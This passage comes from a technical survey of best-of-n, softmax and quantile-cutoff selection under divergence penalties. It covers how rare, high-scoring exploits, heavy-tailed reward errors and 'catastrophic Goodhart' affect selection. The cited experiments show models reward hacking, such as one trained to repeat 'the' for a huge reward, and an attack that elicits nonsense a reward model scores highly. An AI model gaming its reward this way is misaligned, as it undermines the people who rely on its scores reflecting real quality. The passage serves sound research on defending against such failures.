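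The draws can come from a source S that takes less compute to sample than P. Multiplying each weight by P(x)/S(x) corrects for the difference, provided that S can produce everything P can. This is called importance resampling. Rowan and Khisti (2026), in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference*, combine draws from several small language models to imitate selection from a larger one. Among the weightings they consider, the one with the lowest bound on KL divergence replaces S(x) with the average probability of x across the sources. A candidate that one source would never produce can then still come from another. They stress that minimising the bound doesn't necessarily minimise the divergence. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2βR) for scores between 0 and R, and their experiments set β to 20. For scores between 0 and 1 the factor is e⁴⁰, which makes the bound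 too loose to be useful for those experiments.

### Effective sample size

Softmax weights can make a large pool behave like a small one. Suppose that we use a pool to estimate the average of some quantity after selection, weighting each draw by wᵢ. If the quantity has variance s² and is unrelated to the weights, the weighted average has variance

s² · Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².

An ordinary average of m draws has variance s²/m. Equating the two gives the effective sample size:

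n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² ≈ n/(1 + CV²).

The approximation holds for large pools. Two independent selections from the same pool return the same draw with probability 1/n_eff.

A quantile cutoff gives every surviving draw the same weight, so n_eff is the number of surviving draws, or 10% of the pool when q = 0.1. For softmax selection with normal scores, n_eff/n is exp(−β²σ²), which is 4.6% at the same mean score. Linear weights do better than either, at 12.7%, because they have the smallest chi-squared divergence for a given mean score, and n_eff depends on the draws only through that divergence.

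Softmax selection has the lower KL divergence here but also the smaller effective sample size. The effective sample size depends on the average density ratio, while KL divergence depends on the average of its logarithm, so large ratios affect the effective sample size far more. In general, n_eff/n is at most exp(−KL). The cutoff reaches this limit because all its surviving candidates have the same ratio. For softmax selection with normal scores, n_eff/n is exp(−2KL).

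An effective sample size computed from a pool can be misleadingly high if the pool is missing rare candidates with large weights. In the running example at λ = 1, n_eff/n is 20% in a very large pool. A pool of 100 draws has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, and without them n_eff/n is about 61%. Collecting more draws can therefore lower n_eff/n, and the lower value correctly reflects how much of the softmax distribution depends on rare candidates.

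The problem is worse when a candidate consists of many parts. If m independent parts contribute equally and additively to the score, the candidate's weight is a product of m factors. If each factor has a squared coefficient of variation c, the effective share is 1/(1 + c)ᵐ. With c = 0.1, the share is 39% for ten parts but less than one in 10,000 for 100 parts.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* reaches the same conclusion about long sequences and compares selecting whole candidates with selecting each part separately. If a candidate has 100 parts, each independently right with probability one half, only about one in 25,000 whole candidates has at least 70 parts right. Drawing each part four times and keeping a right one if it appears gets about 94 parts right. Exact softmax selection would give the same distribution whether applied to whole candidates or to parts, if the temperatures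 matched, so the two methods differ only in how many samples they need. However, part-by-part selection needs a score for every part, and the parts of real candidates are seldom independent.

### Regret when the score is wrong

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, combine the error from a finite pool with the error in the score. They bound the regret, which is the best attainable true value minus the expected true value of the selected candidate. Let C_r be the reciprocal of the probability, under P, of the candidates with the highest score, and C_v the same for those with the highest true value. For scores and true values between 0 and R, soft best-of-n satisfies

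regret ≤ √ε_β · (√C_r + √C_v) + 2R · √(½ log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n)) + λ log C_v.

The first term reflects errors in the score, the second the finite pool and the third the restraint that softmax selection exercises by not always taking the top score. The error measure is

ε_β = λ log E_P[exp((r − v)²/λ)],

which lies between the mean squared error and the largest squared error. For best-of-n, the last term disappears and the largest squared error takes the place of ε_β. If the score is perfect, best-of-n therefore has the smaller bound. If it is flawed, soft best-of-n can have the smaller one, because reducing β reduces ε_β.

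This comparison is less informative than it looks. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality lets us use the ordinary mean squared error for both rules, and the supposed advantage of a smaller ε_β then disappears. Softmax selection does have a real advantage, which Aminian and colleagues' theorem leaves out by using C_r for both rules. The same proof works for softmax selection with 1 + CV² in place of C_r, and that is never larger. With an unlimited pool and mean squared error ε², the bounds become

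softmax: ε · (√(1 + CV²) + √C_v) + λ log C_v,

top score: ε · (√C_r + √C_v).

In the running example, with an exploit worth −10, no regret can exceed 12. For softmax selection at λ = 1, the original theorem gives a bound of 516, the revised bound is 4.9, and the actual regret is 1.57. For always taking the top score, the original bound is 522, the revised bound is 16.5, and the actual regret is 12. Smoothing helps here because it avoids the very large density ratio that comes from always choosing an exploit. It doesn't guarantee an improvement over P, whose regret is lower here, at 1.41.

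Aminian and colleagues also bound the divergence of soft best-of-n from P:

KL(Qₙ‖P) ≤ log(n/(1 + (n − 1) · exp(−βR))).

The upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from P is zero at β = 0 and approaches log n as β grows. With scores between 0 and 1, λ = 1 and 16 draws, the divergence is at most 0.90 nats.

One experiment used OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter language model, to generate answers to harmful or adversarial questions, and either a strong or a weak reward model to select among them. Another language model's ratings served as the true value. With the weak reward model, performance declined as the pool grew, and a higher temperature reduced the decline. This agrees with the revised bounds, but the experiment covers one generator and one set of questions, and the ratings are only a proxy for the true value.

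### Noise in the scores

If an error raises a candidate's score by δ, softmax selection multiplies that candidate's odds against every other candidate by exp(βδ). On a 100-question test at 70% accuracy, one standard error is 4.6 points. At λ = 2.28 points, the temperature that produced the seven-point gain above, an upward error of that size multiplies the odds by 7.5.

Under a cutoff, the same error has no effect unless it moves the candidate across the threshold, which changes its selection probability from zero to P(x)/q or the reverse. Raising a single candidate's score by 0.1σ would bring it into the top 10% in only 1.9% of cases. Under softmax selection at λ = 0.57σ, that increase always raises the candidate's odds of selection, but by only 19%.

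Random errors don't average out under softmax selection, because an upward error adds more weight than an equal downward error removes. If the error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average weight is

E[exp(β(v + error))] = exp(βv) · exp(β²τ²/2).

Gaussian noise with variance τ² raises a candidate's expected softmax weight by as much as adding τ²/(2λ) points to its score. When every candidate has the same τ, this effect cancels in a large pool, so on average softmax selection on noisy scores is the same as softmax selection on true values at the same temperature. Noise therefore doesn't reduce the real gain at a fixed λ. It does reduce the real gain from a cutoff at a fixed q, by 29% compared with perfect scores when half the variance of the scores is noise.

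Softmax selection needs a larger pool to compensate for noise. Noise multiplies the effective sample size by exp(−β²τ²), so at λ = 0.57σ, when half the variance is noise, the pool must be 4.7 times as large. Rattray and Shapiro found a similar tradeoff in an evolutionary algorithm that trained a simple neural network, scoring each candidate on a fresh batch of examples. With weak selection and a large problem, a suitable increase in population size removed the effects of the noise from small batches, which let them work out the most efficient batch size.

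The effective sample size gives a simple version of that calculation. Suppose that a team can afford a fixed number of test questions in total and draws separate questions for each candidate. With m questions per candidate, the number of candidates is proportional to 1/m and the noise variance is s²/m, where s² is the variance of a single answer's score. The effective sample size is then proportional to

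(1/m) · exp(−β²s²/m),

which is largest at m = β²s². At that point, the standard deviation of the noise equals the temperature. For 70% accuracy and λ = 2.28 points, this means about 400 questions per configuration. Using the same questions for every candidate can need fewer, because any error that all candidates share cancels from the softmax odds and leaves a cutoff's ranking unchanged.

Softmax selection favours candidates with noisier scores. Consider two configurations with a true accuracy of 70%, one tested on 100 questions and the other on 1,000. In a large pool at λ = 2.28 points, the less tested one has on average 6.2 times the weight, equivalent to a 4.1-point advantage. The effect depends on having many competitors. If these two are the only candidates, each is selected half the time, because the difference between their errors is equally likely to favour either one.

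A cutoff also favours noisy scores when a candidate's true value is below the threshold, because only noise can then lift its score above it, but the cutoff limits how much noise can help. An example is a candidate of average true value in a large pool, with the two rules compared at a mean gain of 1.755σ.

| Standard deviation of the candidate's noise | Average density ratio, softmax | Average density ratio, cutoff |
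| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5σ | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| σ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2σ | 101 | 2.6 |

Such a candidate passes the threshold at most half the time, however noisy its score, so its average density ratio under the cutoff is at most 5. Under softmax selection, only the number of draws limits that ratio.

Softmax selection and truncation selection therefore favour different candidates when scores are noisy. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* shows that proportional selection, which makes a candidate's probability proportional to its measured fitness, optimizes for the highest expected fitness, while truncation selection has a different objective. Softmax selection is proportional selection with exp(r/λ) as the fitness, so it favours candidates with a high average of exp(r/λ), which can come from either a better true value or a more variable score. Truncation selection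 favours candidates with a high probability of scoring above the cutoff.

Soft best-of-n is exactly equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise, with standard deviation 1.28λ, to each score in the pool and taking the highest total. Aminian and colleagues give this as another motivation for the rule. At λ = 2.28 points, the added noise has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, less than the 4.6 points of measurement error from a 100-question test, so the choice of configuration depends more on luck in the test than on the noise the selector adds deliberately.

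## How much probability a rare exploit receives

Softmax selection makes a rare exploit more likely the higher it scores, while a quantile cutoff sets a ceiling that no score can raise. Suppose that an exploit has probability ε under P and score s, and let A be the average of exp(βr) over all other candidates. Then Z = (1 − ε)A + ε · exp(βs), and softmax selection picks the exploit with probability ε · exp(βs)/Z. The odds show the effect of the score more clearly:

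Q(exploit)/(1 − Q(exploit)) = ε/(1 − ε) · exp(βs)/A.

Each increase of λ in the score multiplies these odds by e. Under a cutoff, the exploit's probability is at most ε/q for every s.

In the running example at λ = 1, A is 2.32. An exploit that scores 5 has a 6% chance of being selected, one that scores 7.75 has a 50% chance, and one that scores 10 has a 90% chance. Under a 10% cutoff, the chance is 1% at all three scores. The next table adds two intermediate rules: softmax selection with its temperature readjusted to keep the KL divergence at 0.431 nats, and the linear weights from a chi-squared penalty.

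| Exploit's score | Softmax, λ = 1 | Softmax, KL = 0.431 nats | Linear weights, λ = 0.735 | Cutoff, q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 10.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | >99.9% | 11.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 11.3% | 13.6% | 1.0% |

The cutoff's ceiling on the probability of an exploit is useful only while q is well above ε. At q = 0.1%, the cutoff selects an exploit every time. ε must be the total probability of all exploits that P can produce, so a thousand different exploits, each with a probability of one in a million, are together as dangerous as the single type in the example.

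### What a KL budget guarantees

A fixed KL budget does limit the exploit's share, but only weakly. Let a be the probability that Q gives the exploit, and K the divergence of Q from P. Merging all other candidates into one group can't increase the divergence, so

K ≥ a log(a/ε) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − ε)) ≥ a log(1/ε) − log 2.

The second inequality holds because a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) is never below −log 2, and −(1 − a) log(1 − ε) is never negative. Rearranging gives

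a ≤ (K + log 2)/log(1/ε).

The 2017 paper *Learners that Use Little Information* proves this bound in bits and shows that it can be tight. In its example, Q raises an event's probability from 1/n to 1/2, and the bound also approaches 1/2 as n grows.

With 0.431 nats and ε = 0.001, the bound is 16.3%. Solving the first inequality exactly lowers this to 11.4%, the limit that the third column of the table approaches. To stay within its budget as the exploit's score rises, softmax selection must keep raising its temperature. Eventually it uses almost the whole budget on the exploit and hardly distinguishes between ordinary candidates.

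The KL bound depends on ε only through its logarithm, so rarity gives little protection. If the exploit becomes 100 times rarer, the KL bound falls from 16.3% to 9.8%. Under a chi-squared budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a ≤ √(ε(1 + χ²)), which becomes ten times smaller. The cutoff's bound, ε/q, becomes 100 times smaller. These are worst cases over all possible scores. If the exploit still scores 5, softmax selection at λ = 1 also reduces its probability almost a hundredfold, to 0.06%. So a designer who relies on a KL budget is assuming that exploits don't score too high.

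### Clipping the score

A simple way to enforce that is to replace every score above some level t with t. In the running example, clipping at 2 makes an exploit look like a good candidate. At λ = 1, its share falls from 6.0% to 0.3%, and if an exploit is again worth −10, the mean true value rises from 0.43 to 1.06. At λ = 0.5, the mean rises from −6.69 to 1.48.

Clipping also gives softmax selection the cutoff's guarantee. If a fraction q of P scores at least t, those candidates alone contribute q · exp(t/λ) to Z. No clipped score exceeds t, so no density ratio can exceed

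exp(t/λ)/Z ≤ 1/q.

This holds at every temperature. As λ goes to zero, clipped softmax selection becomes sampling from the top fraction q. In the example, q is 10%, and exploits receive 1% of the probability in this limit. At higher temperatures, selection still favours good candidates over fair ones and fair over poor, but less strongly.

Raising the clipping threshold t from 2 to 4 gives the exploit a share of 2.3%, while lowering it to 1 would make good candidates indistinguishable from fair ones. Clipping is also wrong when extreme scores are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent whose proper reward is profit, which occasionally takes extreme values. Clipping would remove the agent's incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller. However, the paper notes that researchers who train agents on Atari games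 routinely clip changes in the game score to between −1 and 1.

### The cap from a finite pool

Soft best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most n, whatever the score and the temperature. In the exact formula from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the density ratio Qₙ(x)/P(x) is n times x's average share of the pool's total weight when x is one of the draws. A share can't exceed 1, so Qₙ(x) ≤ n · P(x). This cap exists because an exploit must be in the pool to be selected, and the chance that n draws include one is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε. The same cap applies to best-of-n and to any other rule that picks from n independent draws. It also means that selection multiplies the average of any non-negative hidden loss by at most n, just as a cutoff multiplies it by at most 1/q.

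With 100 draws in the running example, the pool contains an exploit 9.5% of the time. At λ = 1, soft best-of-n picks an exploit that scores 5 about 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.0% for exact softmax selection. If the exploit scores 10, the probabilities are 9.4% and 90%. The error from using a finite pool is therefore beneficial here, because most of the weight the pool fails to reproduce is on rare, very high scores.

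A pool of n = 1/q draws has the same cap on an exploit's probability as a cutoff at q but is less efficient. Best-of-10 gives an exploit a 1% chance, like the 10% cutoff, but its mean score is 1.68 instead of 2.03 because more than a third of pools of ten contain nothing better than a fair candidate. Enlarging the pool to find better candidates raises the cap proportionally, and beyond 1/ε draws the cap no longer limits the exploit's probability.

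### Heavy-tailed scores

Heavy-tailed scores are a case in which Z is infinite and softmax selection is undefined. A score is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

exp(tx) · P(r > x) → ∞ as x grows,

so that high scores become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. For every x, Z is at least exp(βx) · P(r > x), and therefore Z is infinite at every temperature. Score minus penalty then has no maximum either. If the selector may only pick candidates that score at most m, the best attainable value is λ times the logarithm of Z restricted to those candidates, and this grows without limit as m rises. Raising the price λ of divergence doesn't help.

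Kwa and colleagues prove something stronger. For any heavy-tailed P, any target M and any budget, however small, there is a distribution Q with a mean score above M and a KL divergence from P within the budget. The construction raises the total probability of scores above a high level t to c/t and scales the rest down. The mean then rises by at least about c, because a probability of c/t moves to scores above t. The divergence is about

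(c/t) · log(c/(t · P(r > t))),

which goes to zero as t grows.

For example, suppose that scores start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that their mean under P is 1.5. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion draws. Raising their probability to 1% lifts the mean to about 16.5, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 from one in 10¹⁵ to one in 10,000 lifts the mean by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. The mean therefore rises more per nat when the added probability goes further out in the tail. The opposite is true of normally distributed scores, because moving the same probability to a score twice as far from the mean takes about four times as many nats.

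If Z is finite at some temperature λ, a limited divergence means a limited mean score, because the identity behind the optimality theorem gives E_Q[r] ≤ λ log Z + λ KL(Q‖P) for every Q. Kwa and colleagues prove this too, and show that the gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. If the true value v is light-tailed under P but errors make r heavy-tailed, some distributions have an arbitrarily high mean score and a divergence close to zero, so their mean true value is hardly better than under P. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. True value could also be far worse than under P if the potential harm is heavy-tailed as well.

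Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models that write one word at a time, where the score depends only on the finished text. The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but not that training finds them. The researchers think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which might still allow the true value to rise. They consider a cap on divergence more dangerous, because the score can keep rising within the cap only if the hacks become more extreme.

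### Independent errors

Softmax selection works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Write the score as r = v + e, where v is the true value and e is the error. As with normal measurement noise, an independent error multiplies the average softmax weight by the same factor at every value of v. The factor cancels, so the selected true values have the same distribution as if the score had been v. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the mean true value without limit if v has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also prove this result, but their theorem requires Z to be finite at every temperature. Exponentially distributed errors with a mean of one point are not heavy-tailed, but they make Z infinite when λ is 1 or less.

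Kwa and colleagues also analyse selection that keeps only candidates scoring at least t, which is a quantile cutoff with q = P(r ≥ t). Among those candidates, the density of the true value v is proportional to its density under P times the factor P(e ≥ t − v). If errors have a very light tail, such as a normal one, this factor rises more and more steeply with v as t increases, and the mean true value grows without limit. If errors have a heavy tail, the factor is almost flat for moderate v when t is large. Each candidate that clears the threshold then does so because of an enormous error, and the true values look like an ordinary sample from P. Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean true value returns to its average under P as t goes to infinity, if the error's tail is regular enough and sufficiently heavier than that of v. Exponential errors fall in between. If their mean is m, the factor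 approaches a multiple of exp(v/m) as t increases, so a very strict cutoff selects true values like softmax selection at λ = m, and raising t further brings no more gain.

So cutoffs also fail under heavy-tailed errors, but only as the threshold t rises. This is compatible with the bound on hidden costs, which multiplies the average cost under P by 1/q. Heavy tails don't change 1/q when q is fixed, but as t goes to infinity, q goes to zero and the bound becomes uninformative. With independent errors, this failure never makes the candidates above the threshold worse on average than those under P, because the factor P(e ≥ t − v) never decreases with v.

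Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one candidate in a thousand, regardless of its true value, has an error that puts it above all the others. The mean true value of the selected candidates rises from 1.74 with a 10% cutoff to 2.43 with a 1% cutoff. It then falls to 1.68 at 0.2%, where half of the selected candidates have the large error, and to zero at 0.1%, where all of them do.

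Independence between the error and the true value v matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which v is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if v lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. For each v, the error is light-tailed and averages zero, yet very high scores come almost entirely from candidates with v between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the mean true value above it goes to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because candidates in this group with a higher v are still more likely to clear the threshold. Their point still holds, since the mean stays bounded.

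### Tests with artificial heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested how soon the effect sets in by running best-of-n on synthetic scores, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. The true values had a standard deviation of 2, and the errors were independent, in most cases with a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed errors from lognormal or Student t distributions, it rose and then declined, and in five of six combinations the decline began at an n between about 100 and 1,000. With errors from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never did noticeably better than a random draw.

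They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model with a KL penalty that adjusted to keep the divergence near a target. A reward model's score served as the true value, and the training reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and its reward exceeded one billion. The experiment shows that an ordinary training algorithm can find the kind of solution the theorem describes, but the researchers added the flaw deliberately and note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

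In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which stretches the tails without changing the ranking. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the stretched scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they rose and levelled off. A quantile cutoff or best-of-n would make the same choices with or without the stretching, since both depend only on the order of the scores.

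The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so at equal weight a higher order penalizes the same change in the model's behaviour at least as heavily. Their theory, which is more convincing, shows that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the mean score finite for a broad class of heavy tails. At order 2, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the rise in the mean score to σ · √χ². That bound is finite whenever the variance under P is finite.

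Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a given n, best-of-n can inflate the mean score only by a limited amount. If scores exceed x with probability about exp(−x^θ), the mean grows like (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This holds for the score, but in synthetic experiments by Kwa and colleagues, the true value could still fall back towards its average under P while the score grew slowly.

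### Are real scores heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues used two reward models from that time to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave roughly normally distributed scores on random tokens. Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly normally distributed scores on the written texts and ambiguous results on random tokens. Kwa and colleagues judged both reward models to be light-tailed in practice, since language models don't usually produce random tokens.

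Sampling can miss rare exploits, however. If 16,000 texts contain no exploit, one can be 95% confident only that exploits are rarer than about one in 5,300. Kwa and colleagues therefore searched directly for token sequences with a high score. The best one scored only about two points above typical text, and its log probability under Llama 2 was −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. Under softmax selection, a candidate this improbable would have to outscore ordinary text by about 1,340λ points to compete with it. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, and many similar sequences may exist whose probabilities add up.

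These measurements date from 2024. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. They also ran an attack that trained a small language model to produce token sequences, including nonsense, that an eight-billion-parameter reward model scored highly. Under a KL penalty, the resulting rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 weakened both effects. These results are evidence that the reward model has exploitable flaws, but not that its scores are heavy-tailed under P, because training had already shifted the language model towards the exploits. Whether softmax selection has an optimum depends on the tail under P.

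A light tail does not guarantee protection against exploits. The running example has only four scores and no tail at all, yet softmax selection at λ = 0.5 picks an exploit 71% of the time. In earlier experiments, optimising a reward model eventually reduced true quality. Kwa and colleagues note that if reward models are light-tailed, their theorem would rule out this result for independent errors, so they suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the true value.

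### Discarding the top scores as well

If the highest scores are the least trustworthy, a selector could exclude them too. Such a trimmed cutoff samples from P restricted to candidates between, say, the 90th and the 99th percentile. In general, it discards the top fraction τ and keeps the rest of the top fraction q, so that

Q(x) = P(x)/(q − τ) for the candidates that remain.

With q = 0.1 and τ = 0.01 in the running example, only good candidates remain, and the mean true value is 2.00, compared with 1.88 for the plain 10% cutoff. Trimming can also help more generally when errors are independent and heavy-tailed. As the score rises, the average true value of candidates with that score first increases and later falls back towards the average under P, so the highest-scoring candidates are worse on average than those just below them. Trimming does little harm when the scores are sound. For normally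 distributed scores, discarding the top 1% lowers the mean of the top 10% from 1.755 to 1.65 standard deviations above average.

Trimming is not guaranteed to help. Its largest density ratio is 1/(q − τ), or 11.1 in the example, so its bound on hidden costs is slightly worse than the plain cutoff's factor of 10. An exploit that scores just below the trimmed region would have a 1.1% chance of selection instead of 1%. A plain cutoff is already the best response when the designer knows only the average size of the errors under P, so trimming can be better only under a further assumption, such as that errors grow faster than the score.

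A designer who knew the distributions of true values and errors would do best to choose the score at which the average true value is highest, without randomising. But small mistakes about the tail of the errors can change that score a lot. Always choosing the candidate at the 99th percentile has the same weakness in a more extreme form. It gives one candidate a density ratio of 1/P(x), so if that candidate is an exploit, the selector picks it every time.

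### When softmax selection is the safer rule

Some bad candidates have scores that aren't extreme. For normally distributed scores, a 10% cutoff and softmax selection at λ = 0.57σ give the same mean score. The two rules multiply a candidate's probability as follows.

| Score above the mean | Density ratio, softmax | Density ratio, cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1.5σ | 3.0 | 10 |
| 2σ | 7.2 | 10 |
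| 3σ | 41 | 10 |
| 5σ | 1,390 | 10 |

The ratios are equal at 2.19σ. About 86% of the candidates that the cutoff keeps score below that, and softmax selection boosts them less than the cutoff does. If 2% of candidates are harmful and a mild scoring flaw gives them all scores around 1.5σ, the cutoff picks a harmful candidate 20% of the time and softmax selection does so 6% of the time. If they scored 3σ instead, the cutoff would still pick one 20% of the time, but softmax selection would do so 46% of the time. Softmax selection is therefore safer when errors are common and small enough to leave bad candidates among many sound ones with similar scores. It also has the advantage when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, because such errors don't reduce its real gain at a given temperature.

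In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose choosing the rule separately for each prompt. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail from the sampled answers' scores, then uses weights between exponential and linear. They tested it on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the pool grew, best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically gained accuracy and then lost it, while linear weights levelled off early. Their method reached higher peaks than linear weights without the later decline. The estimated tails differed widely across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, which supports choosing the rule prompt by prompt.

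Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to 1 and light when such answers are very rare. For light tails, they recommend nearly exponential weights to find the rare excellent answer. This works if the rare high scorers are mostly good, but it is the wrong choice if they are mostly exploits, as in the running example. The selector can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone.

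## Setting the temperature or the cutoff in practice

The temperature λ has the same units as the scores, so a team that switches from reporting accuracy as a percentage to reporting it as a fraction must also divide λ by 100. A quantile cutoff q keeps the same candidates without adjustment because it depends only on their order. The cutoff also gives the rule's worst-case factor directly, as 1/q. Finding such a limit from λ requires also knowing the distribution of the scores.

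Some changes of scale keep the order of the candidates but stretch part of the range, and adjusting λ cannot undo them. Suppose three configurations have accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99%. At λ = 4 points, softmax selection multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 3.5, and the odds of the third over the second by 2.7. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are also a reasonable way to report accuracy, but on that scale the step from 95% to 99% is the larger one. If the team scores by log-odds and picks λ to keep the first factor at 3.5, the second becomes 16.

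In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied soft best-of-n to a robot's candidate movements. They tested three different errors in the scoring program, and the typical spread of scores within a pool was 0.110, 0.025 or 0.023, depending on the error. To deal with the problem of units, they divided each score by the typical spread for that error, so their β = 8 corresponds to λ = 0.014 in the first case and λ = 0.003 in the third. Dividing by the spread corrects for units but not for the shape of the score distribution.

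### How each setting fails

A cutoff can become stricter for a long time without visible harm and then fail quickly. This happens in the running example when exploits are again worth −10.

| Cutoff q | Exploit's share | Mean score | Mean true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1% | 2.03 | 1.88 |
| 5% | 2% | 2.06 | 1.76 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.30 | 0.80 |
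| 0.5% | 20% | 2.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 3.50 | −4.00 |

Lowering the cutoff q helps until it reaches 10%. Below that, a stricter cutoff doesn't select better ordinary candidates, and each halving of q doubles the exploit's share. A team that watched only the score while lowering q would see it improve steadily and couldn't tell where to stop.

The temperature affects individual candidates more smoothly than the cutoff does, because a small change in β changes every probability slightly, while a small change in q can remove a candidate altogether. But selection can still fail suddenly as β increases. The exploit's share jumped from 0.8% at β = 0.5 to 71% at β = 2.

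The cutoff's failure is easier to plan for, because the point at which it occurs depends only on how common exploits are. If exploits have probability ε under P and the designer will accept at most a fraction a of them among the selected candidates, q should be at least ε/a. With ε = 0.1% and a = 5%, the minimum is 2%. However, ε is hard to estimate. Someone who examines 200 draws from P and finds no exploit can be 95% confident only that ε is below about 1.5%, which raises the minimum q to about 30% for the same a.

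### Softmax over percentile ranks

A hybrid rule applies softmax weights to ranks instead of scores. Replace each score by its percentile u, the fraction of P that scores below the candidate, with random order among ties. Under P, u is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, so Z no longer depends on them:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(βu) du = (exp(β) − 1)/β.

The density ratio exp(βu)/Z is largest at u = 1, where it equals

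β/(1 − exp(−β)).

For β above about 5, the largest factor by which a candidate's probability can rise over P is almost exactly β, so β can be read much like 1/q. At β = 10, for example, no candidate becomes more than about ten times as likely as under P.

At β = 10, 63% of the rule's selections come from the top tenth of P, and most of the rest come from just below it. In the running example, it selects a good candidate 62% of the time, a fair one 36% and an exploit 1.0%. The exploit's share is the same as under a 10% cutoff, and it doesn't change if the exploit scores 100 instead of 5. The mean score is 1.66, compared with 2.03 for the cutoff, which has the highest possible mean for any rule with that cap.

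Using ranks is a disadvantage when large differences in score are real, because a candidate that leads by a wide margin gets no more weight than one that leads narrowly. The odds between two candidates also depend on the others, because they equal exp(β · s), where s is the fraction of P that scores between the two. If a search program starts producing many middling designs, the odds of selecting a design just above them over one just below will rise.

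Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use percentiles to train language models. Their method starts from the formula for the optimal distribution, rearranged as

λ · log(Q*(x)/P(x)) = r(x) − λ log Z.

If the trainer knew Z, they could use ordinary regression, adjusting the model until the left side, computed from the model's probabilities, matches the right side for each training answer. But Z differs from prompt to prompt and depends mostly on rare high scores. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate at λ = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With percentiles, Z is λ(exp(1/λ) − 1) for every prompt, so only u has to be estimated.

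They estimated the percentile u by comparing each training answer with between one and 20 answers from the original model. On one dataset they used a single comparison, so every estimate was either 0 or 1. The method still did well. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average test pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO, a standard method that learns from pairs of answers. In automated chat evaluations that adjust for length, it came first or tied for first among four methods. These evaluations compare whole training methods, so they don't show how much the percentiles contributed.

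Matrenok and colleagues point out that using percentiles makes the penalty comparable across tasks. Their experiments include λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.003, which correspond to β = 10 and β = 333 on the percentile scale and give caps similar to those of 10% and 0.3% cutoffs. They also interpret the resulting distribution as an approximation to best-of-n with n = β + 1.

### Choosing a setting from a KL budget

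With a cutoff, a budget of ε nats translates into q = exp(−ε) for any scores without ties, so one nat allows q = 37%. With softmax selection on raw scores, the answer depends on the distribution. The formula λ = σ/√(2ε) works for normal scores. Otherwise the designer can draw a pool of n candidates, compute their softmax weights wᵢ at a trial β, scale them to sum to one, and estimate the divergence as

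log n + Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

This estimate rises with β, so one can raise or lower β until it matches the budget.

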